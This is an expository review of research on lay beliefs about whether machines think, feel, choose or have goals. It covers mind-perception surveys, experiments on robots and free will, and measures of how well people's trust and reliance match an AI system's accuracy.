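# Lay beliefs about machine agency and how well people calibrate their trust in AI

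## What it means for a belief about machines to predict calibrated trust

A lay theory of machine agency is a non-expert's set of beliefs about whether machines think, feel, choose or want, used to explain and predict what they do. In one common version, machines have no free will, emotions or goals of their own. More than a billion people now use artificial intelligence (AI), and such beliefs could affect, among other things, how people use its advice, how dangerous they think it is, and whom they blame when it does harm. The questions are whether the beliefs have these effects, and whether they make people's trust fit a system's real reliability better or worse.

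A person might ask a chatbot which box on a tax form applies, remark that it is only a program, and then copy its answer onto the form. The remark expresses a belief about machines that seems to be a reason for caution, but copying the answer shows no caution. Whether the person made a mistake is a separate question, which depends on whether the answer was right and whether the person had any way to tell.

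A person can have little trust in AI and still use it heavily. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from human experts and from AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but kept using it: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but consulted them less, because they feared looking incompetent. Interviews with eight volunteers cannot show how common this pattern is.

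### Beliefs, trust and reliance

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. Following a 2007 survey, psychologists commonly divide it into two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act. Some studies measure a similar concept and call it intelligence. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel sensations and emotions. A person can believe that a chess program plans a good deal but feels no pain. Autonomy is a separate concept, the perceived capacity to set one's own goals and act without direction from others.

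Anthropomorphism is broader than any of these because it means attributing any human trait to something that is not human. It may not match what people say they believe. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews experiments going back to the 1990s in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing they were machines. A questionnaire about machine minds may therefore miss part of how a person treats the machine.

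The vocabulary of trust comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or actions. Lee and See place both in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A lay theory of machine agency is a belief, so it comes at the start of this sequence, and workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all intervene before it affects what a person does.

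Lee and See also popularized the idea of calibrated trust, which they credit to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994. They define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See add that trust should rise and fall with capability (resolution) and should attach to particular functions and moments (specificity). Someone who rates their trust in every system at six out of ten has poor resolution, even if six is the right average. For AI advice, calibration is best understood to include resolution and specificity,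 as the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

Two kinds of mismatch are over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting AI output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures that are easier to collect but don't take into account whether the advice was correct. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale, so someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and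 settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

### Why the level of trust is not its calibration

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 70 and the person on the other 30. Ana accepts the AI's answer on 90 questions chosen at random, so on average she accepts 63 of its 70 right answers and 27 of its 30 wrong ones. Ben accepts it on 60 questions, also chosen at random, which gives an average of 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Cara accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones.

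| | AI answers accepted | Right ones accepted (of 70) | Wrong ones accepted (of 30) | Final answers right (of 100) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 63 | 27 | 66 | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | 60 | 42 | 18 | 54 | 60% | 40% |
| Cara | 65 | 60 | 5 | 85 | 17% | 14% |

Ben and Cara accept the AI's answer almost equally often, but their scores differ by 31 correct answers. They would look nearly alike in a study that recorded only acceptance, or on a trust questionnaire that tracked acceptance perfectly. Ana does better than Ben only because the AI is usually right, and she is no better than he is at telling when it is wrong.

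Signal detection theory quantifies this by separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice they accept, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a negative c means a leaning towards accepting advice. Ana and Ben both have a d′ of zero and differ only in bias, which is about −1.3 for Ana and −0.25 for Ben. Cara has a d′ of about 2 and a bias close to zero.

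Real people do much worse than Cara. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and rejected it 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. In the formulas above, those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 toward rejecting the AI's answer. Several of the systems were older, specialised classifiers, so the exact rates may not apply to people using current chatbots.

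A change in how much people rely on an AI can also look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. The fuller display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. People who saw it followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The drop in overriding is less certain, and the experiment detected it for the separate verdicts but not for the explanations. Overall, the change still looks like a step from Ben towards Ana, with no sign of a move towards Cara.

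A rival definition of over-reliance can reverse the diagnosis. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies if that level is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. Suppose nothing in the 100 questions helps anyone tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rational policy is then to accept all 100 and get 70 right. By this standard Ana *under*-relies, even though she accepts 27 of the AI's 30 wrong answers.

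If the questions contain enough information to sort every answer correctly, the rational level is 70 acceptances and the perfect score is 100. Someone who accepts 90 answers can score at most 80. Ana's shortfall of 34 therefore divides into 20 for accepting too many answers and 14 for accepting the wrong ones. Ben's shortfall of 46 divides into 10 for how many he accepted and 36 for which ones, so most of it comes from poor sorting. Guo and colleagues rightly point out that an error count alone does not show what a person could have done better. The count is still the more common measure, and the table uses it for over-reliance and under-reliance.

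### From a belief to a misjudgment

It is tempting to go straight from "people think machines have no minds" to "people misjudge AI". The step needs an argument with four premises:

1. People hold the belief.
2. The belief shifts their trust in AI, the threat they perceive from it, or the blame they assign.
3. The shift leads them away from what the facts warrant.
4. Changing the belief would correct the misjudgment.

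Surveys can establish that people hold the belief if the sample represents the population and the wording is precise. The question "Does it have goals?" is imprecise because it could mean "Does it work towards a target?" or "Does it want anything?", and one person may reasonably answer the two differently.

To show that the belief has any effect, researchers need an experiment that changes only the belief, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same system. If the claim concerns reliance, they must also record what people do. A correlation between two questionnaire answers is not enough. If people who attribute more mind to a chatbot also report more trust in it, the attribution may have raised the trust, but good experiences with the chatbot or a trusting temperament may have raised both. Temperament is a plausible explanation because Biswas, Erlei and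 Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that before people had seen the AI do anything, they expected its accuracy to be about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation.

Reported trust is also a poor proxy for reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation between the two across people was, on average, quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI system had an overall correlation of 0.43 with their agreement with its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. But the correlations within the separate experimental conditions were negative, so the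 overall figure is weak evidence that stated reliance tracks behaviour. A correlation between questionnaire answers can therefore support the claim, in the second premise, that belief and attitude go together, but it doesn't show which causes which or whether behaviour follows.

It also has no bearing on whether the shift is a mistake. If a belief turns people like Ben into people like Ana, it gains them 12 correct answers with an AI that is right on 70 of the 100 disputed questions. With an AI that is right on only 30, Ana gets 34 right and Ben gets 46, so the same belief loses them 12. The third premise therefore needs a measure of the system's performance as well as the person's response, and it must keep the two kinds of error separate. Intuition is unreliable here. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on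 a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

The claim that changing the belief would correct the misjudgment is the hardest to support. It requires an intervention and a test of whether people afterwards accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A public campaign that turned everyone like Ana into someone like Ben would look like a success to anyone who wanted less trust in AI, but with the AI in the table it would result in 12 fewer correct answers in every 100. The campaign might also change little beyond what people report. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of research on high-stakes settings, finds that drops in reported trust do not consistently produce matching changes in reliance.

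### What counts as getting it right

"What the facts warrant" depends on the outcome. For reliance, the standard is the AI's measured accuracy. Biswas and colleagues could apply it strictly because they scripted their AI to be right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task, and asked people after every answer how likely it was to be right next time. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

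This standard has limits even for advice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration presupposes a way to judge whether an output is correct. They imagine a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, and is injured. The advice was accurate, but the hiker needed an answer to a different question. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job, have no correct answer to check the advice against.

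People's estimates of catastrophic risk from AI also cannot be marked right or wrong, unlike their answers about a skin lesion. Researchers cannot calculate a rate from past catastrophes of this kind, and specialists who offer probabilities disagree widely. Researchers can still show that a belief about machines raises or lowers the threat people perceive, and ask whether the belief is a good reason for the change.

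Blame depends on legal and moral norms, which vary between countries and ethical theories. These norms concern matters such as who could have foreseen the harm, who had control and who owed a duty of care. Two people can agree on every fact about an accident and still divide the blame differently, without either having misunderstood the machine. A judgment of blame can be mistaken about the machine only if it rests on a factual claim about it, for instance that it understood a warning and ignored it.

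## What people believe about machine emotion and consciousness

The premise that people think machines have no feelings is hard to check with a poll. The share of US adults who credit ChatGPT with some form of feeling or consciousness is one in ten in one poll and two in three in another, mostly because the questions differ.

### Two dimensions of mind, or three

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, 2007) reported the survey behind the split between agency and experience. The survey described 13 characters: a man, a woman, a five-year-old girl, a baby, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, a sociable robot, God, and the respondent. Each online questionnaire covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. This gave each character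 an average score on each of 18 capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce the pattern in a large table of scores. If the characters who score high on hunger also score high on fear and joy, the method puts those capacities on one dimension.

Two dimensions explained nearly all the variation in how respondents compared the characters. Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness, accounted for 88%, and agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought, accounted for another 8%. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot fell between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and roughly level with a dead person on experience. These positions are relative because respondents only compared characters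 with one another. They place the robot near the bottom for feeling but don't show whether people thought it felt a little or nothing at all.

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman found three clusters because they looked at which capacities the same person tended to grant or refuse together. Each person rated one entity, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The 2007 analysis used averages for each character, so it could only detect differences between characters. Because a dog and a baby both feel hunger and joy, that analysis groups the two capacities together, even if people think of them as quite different. In the 2017 study, bodily sensations such as hunger and pain formed one cluster ("body"), social emotions such as pride and embarrassment another ("heart"), and perceiving, remembering and pursuing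 goals a third ("mind"). People gave the robot very little body or heart and a fair amount of mind.

The 2007 scheme counts self-control as part of agency, but Weisman and colleagues found that self-restraint and telling right from wrong belong to the heart cluster. This affects how to read later studies of AI, because someone who is sure that a robot remembers and plans but has no conscience will give it a middling agency score that misrepresents both opinions.

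### Robots in philosophers' experiments

Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims about ordinary concepts by questioning ordinary people, found a similar split using short stories. Bryce Huebner (2010) described a being that behaved like a normal person but had either a human or a robotic body, and either a human brain or a computer in its place. People fairly readily agreed that even the version with a robotic body and a computer believed that two plus two is four, but they were less willing to agree that it felt happy or felt pain. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) had found the same pattern with a corporation. It sounded natural to people to say that the company intended or wanted something, but odd to say that it was feeling upset.

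Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the philosophical concept of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have an experience, and that they use different rules for attributing it than for attributing belief and desire. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) disagreed. They told people about a simple robot, Jimmy, that picked out a red box and later received an electric shock. Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, and those in the study denied that Jimmy did either. Non-philosophers also denied that it felt pain but said that it saw red. They were also more willing to say that the robot smelled an unfamiliar chemical than that it smelled a banana or vomit. Sytsma and Machery argued that ordinary people distinguish mental states that are pleasant or unpleasant from those that are neither,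 and have no general concept of felt experience.

People who agree that the robot Jimmy "saw red" may mean only that its camera detected red, not that it had an experience. A recent study supports the idea that some mental words have a sense that doesn't imply experience. Louis Longin and colleagues in Munich gave 1,092 people scenarios in which either an AI or a human reacted more or less strongly to sounds and other people's moods. According to idw's *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (2026), a German press summary, ratings of "awareness" followed much the same pattern for AI and humans, but ratings of "consciousness" did not, with even the most responsive AI scoring below the least responsive human.

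Many people can also separate consciousness from human-like functioning when someone explains the idea. In an experiment in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 68 of 94 people found a nonconscious humanoid conceivable. The dispute over the philosopher's concept of consciousness is unresolved, but it already limits what a poll can show. People who answer "no" to "Can it feel?" may be denying that the machine feels pain or joy while leaving open whether it sees anything. Judgments of consciousness also shift with beliefs about freedom. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, people ascribed more conscious experience to a humanoid whose inputs did not fully determine its behaviour.

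### The survey record

The best-known figure comes from Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). In 2023 they asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. About two thirds chose a number above 1, allowing at least some possibility that it was conscious.

The longest-running survey of these beliefs is Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. It has asked the same questions of new national samples of more than 1,000 US adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that people in 2021 already attributed more mind to AI than the researchers had predicted, and that the ratings had risen by 2023.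 In 2023, about 20% thought that some existing AI was sentient, which the researchers defined as being able to have positive and negative experiences, but only 10% thought that ChatGPT was.

The share of adults who thought that some current AI was sentient had fallen back to about 17% by the newest survey wave, in November 2026, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The share in 2021 was 18%, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points. Ratings of AI's emotions and feelings have also returned to their 2021 level.

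In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They asked how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The means were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large numbers. For the year 2100, the median rose to 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers.

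The two groups differed on whether ability depends on feeling. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. When lay people say that an AI has no feelings, many of them may therefore also be predicting that it will never do certain things well.

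Polls outside the United States are rarer. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) cites a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. Roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average and southern Europeans were more open to the idea, so the American figures may not apply elsewhere.

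### Why the headline figures differ

| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* | Whether ChatGPT is sentient (2023) | 10% yes |
| Sentience Institute | Whether any current AI is sentient (2026) | 17% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Probability that some AI has subjective experience now (2024) | Public median 5% |
| Global Dialogues | Whether they had ever believed their chatbot conscious | About a third yes |
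| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience, from 1 to 100 (2023) | About two thirds above 1 |

The two-thirds figure includes everyone who answered above the bottom of the scale, so an answer of 3 counts as much as an answer of 95. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used a scale of the same length, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). If a third of a sample answered 1 on such a scale and everyone else answered 5, two thirds would count as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT, even though their answers were only about 4% of the way from a clear no to a clear yes.

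A cutoff this low also counts careless answers as belief. Someone who drags a slider to a random point between 1 and 100 has a 99% chance of landing above 1. If a tenth of respondents did this, they would add almost ten points to the share who "attribute some consciousness" but barely change the share who answer above 90. With only one question on consciousness, researchers can't check a respondent's answer against another.

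It is also unclear what an intermediate rating means. A rating of 20 could express a one-in-five chance that ChatGPT is conscious, certainty that it is dimly conscious, or no real opinion. Shevlin describes the 2023 study's ratings as probabilities, whereas *Is AI conscious?* (2024), a press release from Colombatto's university, the University of Waterloo, describes them as "some degree of consciousness", under a headline that most people say yes. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* goes further, citing the study as evidence that chatbots "tend to elicit high attributions of consciousness", but a count of answers above 1 cannot show that the answers were high. Shevlin's reading is the most natural one for a scale whose ends both begin with "clearly", though respondents may not have shared it.

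A different problem with the Global Dialogues question is that asking whether people have believed something "at some point" also counts those who believed it only briefly. Its figure of one third and the AIMS survey's 17% could therefore both be accurate.

People may also be thinking of different machines. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. The AIMS wording, "robots/AIs", lets each person decide which machine to imagine. This may partly explain why twice as many people in 2023 called some AI sentient as called ChatGPT sentient, although "some AI" would attract more agreement anyway because one example is enough.

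The results also depend on the source of the sample. In late 2024 the AIMS team gave its questionnaire to a nationally representative US panel and to users of Prolific, a recruitment website popular with psychologists. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the national panel 17% said sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not and 38% were not sure. On Prolific the figures were 11%, 64% and 25%, so a majority said no only in the Prolific sample. Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and less religious, but the measured demographic differences did not explain the gap, so reweighting a Prolific sample would probably not correct it.

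### Whether people mean what they say

A person who says that a chatbot "wants to help" may be speaking as loosely as someone who says that a car doesn't want to start. Shevlin calls such attributions ironic and contrasts them with unironic ones, which the speaker would sincerely endorse on reflection. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and many users of companion apps may not know which kind they are making. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that, by their own admission, have none. The evidence on consciousness is thinner. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically investigated whether sincere belief or some other state of mind lies behind these attributions.

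Survey answers denying that AI has feelings may also misrepresent what people believe. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that almost 70% of respondents in the 2026 AIMS wave agreed that most people who are important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. This measures what respondents think their friends and family believe, not what they believe themselves. If they are right about their friends, saying that a chatbot has feelings invites ridicule, and some people may answer "no" or "not sure" to avoid it. No survey cited here measures how many do.

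### Whether using AI makes people see feeling in it

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Conversation may create an impression of a mind, people who already see a mind in it may enjoy the conversation more, or enthusiasm for technology may increase both.

National trends are evidence against a large effect of AI use on belief in AI sentience. ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the 2021 AIMS survey. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If weekly use made a person 10 percentage points more likely to think that some AI is sentient, the share of adults who think so should have risen by about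 6.5 points. Sampling error would be unlikely to hide a rise that large between two AIMS waves, yet the share did not rise. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, and growing hostility to AI could have cancelled out a larger one.

The two 2024 samples show how misleading correlations can be here, since one could use them to argue that familiarity with AI makes people either more or less likely to see a mind in it. On Prolific, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national panel, yet fewer Prolific users believed in sentient AI. But when Pauketat and colleagues broke down the gap in overall mind perception, greater exposure to AI stories, news and products was associated with seeing more mind.

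Experiments that control what people see are more informative. In one described by Ladak and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's agency and experience, read its responses to three short prompts, and rated it again. Both ratings rose. A few minutes of reading can evidently change people's ratings, but months of use may not have the same effect. What the chatbot writes probably matters more than how often people use it. An earlier study, summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, varied the cues in chatbot dialogue and found that self-reflection and emotional expression affected perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. The same cue raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others', which would help explain how average opinion could stay the same even if people talked to chatbots every week. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, describes direct research on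 these causes as sparse.

### Feeling compared with thinking

Ladak and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of actual products. They asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Each person rated 13 of the 26 for experience (physical or emotional pain and pleasure) and agency (planning, working towards goals and exercising self-control). The AI systems' average scores for experience ran from 5 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, a robot puppy. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's, and every system scored below an ant. Average scores for agency were higher, from 22 for Jennie to 39 for Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Jennie's high rank for experience and low rank for agency suggest that a lifelike body and a social purpose may encourage people to see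 feeling in a machine without making them see intelligence.

The agency score of 39 is well below the 94 that people gave an adult human. The question about self-control may have lowered the score, for the reason suggested by the work of Weisman and colleagues. The use of a Prolific sample may have lowered it too, since Prolific users scored AI five points lower than the national panel did on the AIMS index of mind perception. In the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, people rated AI much higher for analytical thinking than for emotion.

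People seem more willing to credit a machine with particular abilities, such as analysing, remembering or noticing, than to say that it thinks. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed AI practitioners and the public on whether AI models are or will become capable of thought and of consciousness. About half of all respondents strongly rejected both.

For feelings, the first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form than "people believe machines feel nothing". Most US adults do not attribute feelings to today's AI, and they think it is considerably more able to think than to feel. But in the 2024 national panel, almost as many people were unsure whether sentient AI exists as said it does not. A study that counts unsure people as believing that machines lack feelings will misjudge the effects of that belief.

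## Free will and goals: what people deny to machines, and in which sense

Someone who says that a chatbot has no free will may mean that it has no soul or that it cannot choose. A better machine could change the person's mind only in the second case, because engineers might build a machine that chooses but could not give it a soul. Similarly, someone who says that a chatbot "has no goals" may mean that it does not work towards a target or that it does not want anything.

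### What people mean by free will

Some scholars have assumed that the ordinary idea of free will is metaphysical, involving a soul that stands outside cause and effect and intervenes in the body. In 2010 the psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked US students what it means to have free will. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025), a review of 36 studies, reports that 65% mentioned making a choice, 33% acting on one's desires, and 29% being free of constraints. Monroe and Malle later interviewed 39 members of the public and asked, among other things, what abilities a robot or a living thing would need to have free will. Of these, 81% said choice was required, 28% a soul, and 22% consciousness.

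People don't always apply the definitions they give, so Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) asked people to judge particular cases. In one of two experiments described in a Brown University press release, 197 online volunteers each read about a character who broke various rules. The character was an ordinary human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. Volunteers generally said that both humans had souls, but that the one who couldn't control his actions lacked free will. They said the cyborg had free will but no soul.

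The other experiment, with 124 volunteers, used characters with every combination of having or lacking a soul and being able or unable to choose. According to Monroe's In-Mind blog post, *Free will without metaphysics*, the capacity for choice that people saw in a character accounted for 41% of the variation in their judgments of free will, and having a soul accounted for 7%. For blame, the figures were 52% and zero.

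We can learn less about machines than about people from these experiments. The robot in the second experiment had neither a soul nor the ability to choose, so we cannot tell which absence lowered its ratings. The cyborg's ratings show that people don't always require a soul for free will, but the cyborg had a human brain. The experiment did not include a character with both a computer for a brain and the ability to choose, which is the case that matters most for AI.

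Lam and Yeung, however, describe a survey of 900 Americans and 900 Singaporeans in which 77% of the Americans and 83% of the Singaporeans said that free will requires an immaterial soul. If they meant this literally, they would have to deny free will to all machines. But 86% of the Americans and 92% of the Singaporeans also accepted two incompatible definitions of free will, one that allows earlier causes to determine our choices and one that does not. People can apparently agree with a statement about free will without accepting what it implies. In another set of experiments, having a soul mattered mostly because people thought a character without one was less able to make conscious decisions. Lam and Yeung call the evidence on such metaphysical questions inconclusive, and most of the studies they reviewed used American samples.

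On balance, denying free will to a machine is mainly a claim about what the machine can do. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on how they judge immoral acts, because people consider whether the particular agent could choose. If people treat machines similarly, the opinion that "machines have no free will" will predict how they judge a system's acts less well than their opinion about what that system is able to choose.

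### Robots that behave exactly like people

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2020) removed differences in behaviour. In their first study, 324 students at Georgia State University read about either humans or future robots that could be distinguished from humans only with something like an X-ray. In both versions, Taylor yells when a car door slams on a hand, Kelly frees a dog's paw from a sewer grate, and Ryan stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute with two boxes of cereal before putting one back. The students then rated statements about free will, responsibility, emotions and other capacities from 1 to 7.

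The robots got lower ratings on every measure, though their averages were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that many students were unsure. Some students had read that the robots learned from experience, and others had read that programmers had given the robots everything they needed in advance. This made no detectable difference to any rating. If people deny machines free will because a machine "only follows its program", the robots that learned should have got higher ratings. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that students may picture all robots as fully programmed and that a few sentences cannot change this.

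Students who thought that the robots had conscious experiences also gave them more free will and more responsibility. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers ran a second study with 278 students, telling some that the robots really feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and the others that the robots only appear to. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd had earlier used a similar design with a robot called Sal, who finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Shepherd's readers tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that such robots were conscious, and tended not to if they had read that they were not.

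The table converts the published test statistics of the two Georgia State studies into standard deviations. The conversion is approximate and assumes that the groups in the second study were the same size.

| Rating | Humans above robots (study 1) | "Conscious" above "non-conscious" robots (study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Moral responsibility | 1.2 | 0.11 (not significant) |
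| Basic emotions, such as fear | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Social emotions, such as guilt | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| Conscious sensations | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 1.7 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Understanding minds | 1.2 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of their free will by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). This effect is much smaller than the gap between humans and robots in the first study. One reason may be that students did not fully accept the description. It said outright that the robots see colours and feel pain, yet ratings of conscious sensations rose by only about half a standard deviation. Unlike Shepherd, the researchers found no effect on moral responsibility.

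They then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the parts that pass through other measured variables, to test which of the other ratings could account for the effect on free will. The description raised free will ratings by 0.31 points in total. It raised social emotion ratings by 0.40 points, and each of those points was associated with another 0.37 points of free will, so social emotions accounted for about 0.15 points of the effect (0.40 × 0.37). Basic emotions accounted for about 0.11 (0.59 × 0.19). Sensation ratings rose the most, by 0.91 points, but each point was associated with only 0.04 points of free will. When they controlled for these ratings, almost none of the original effect remained.

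Nahmias and colleagues take this as support for the philosophical idea that choosing freely requires things to matter to the chooser. They draw on Peter Strawson, who tied responsibility to emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, and on Harry Frankfurt, who tied freedom to what a person cares about. On this view, a robot that could be neither pleased nor disappointed by its breakfast might pick a box of cereal, but it would not be choosing freely, because it has nothing at stake.

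The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers randomly assigned consciousness but not emotion, so students who attributed more free will may also have tended to attribute more emotion. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect of consciousness runs from −0.26 to 0.26, so the data can't exclude a direct effect almost as large as the total effect.

Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, object to how such studies interpret the word "conscious". They argue that in ordinary use it mostly means being awake, aware and exercising control. A reader who learns that a robot is "not conscious" may conclude that it does not know what it is doing, which would be an obvious reason to deny it free will, whether or not it feels anything. The Georgia State results only partly support this objection. If students had understood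 "non-conscious" as "unaware and out of control", they should have rated the robots lower on the ability to deliberate and to evaluate their own behaviour, but those ratings barely changed.

Sytsma and Snater also collected their own data, reported in the chapter's *Supplemental Materials*. They recruited 886 people from more than 100 countries by advertising a free personality test. Some participants imagined that scientists had made an android duplicate of them, with a computer simulation of their brain in a body that looked the same from outside. Others imagined a molecule-for-molecule physical copy. Everyone rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 to 7, and the researchers used cluster analysis to group statements that drew similar answers. Free will fell into a group with self-awareness, self-consciousness and being conscious. Emotions mostly fell into a different group, although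 one version of the analysis put the two groups next to each other.

Similar answers to two statements do not show that one judgment depends on the other, so they don't refute the emotional account. To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter would have to describe some robots as self-aware but unemotional and others as emotional but not self-aware.

On average, people rated the android 4.35 for free will, about 4.5 for having goals and ambitions, and 4.93 for making choices, all above the scale's midpoint of 4. The physical copy's score for free will, 4.62, was not reliably different from the android's. People who imagined the physical copy had read that the scientists would be unable to copy their soul, if they had one. They still leaned towards granting the copy free will, which is hard to reconcile with the survey in which most people called a soul necessary. More religious people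 gave the android somewhat less free will (a correlation of −0.18). Only 41% of those who reached an attention check passed it, but those who passed answered much like the others.

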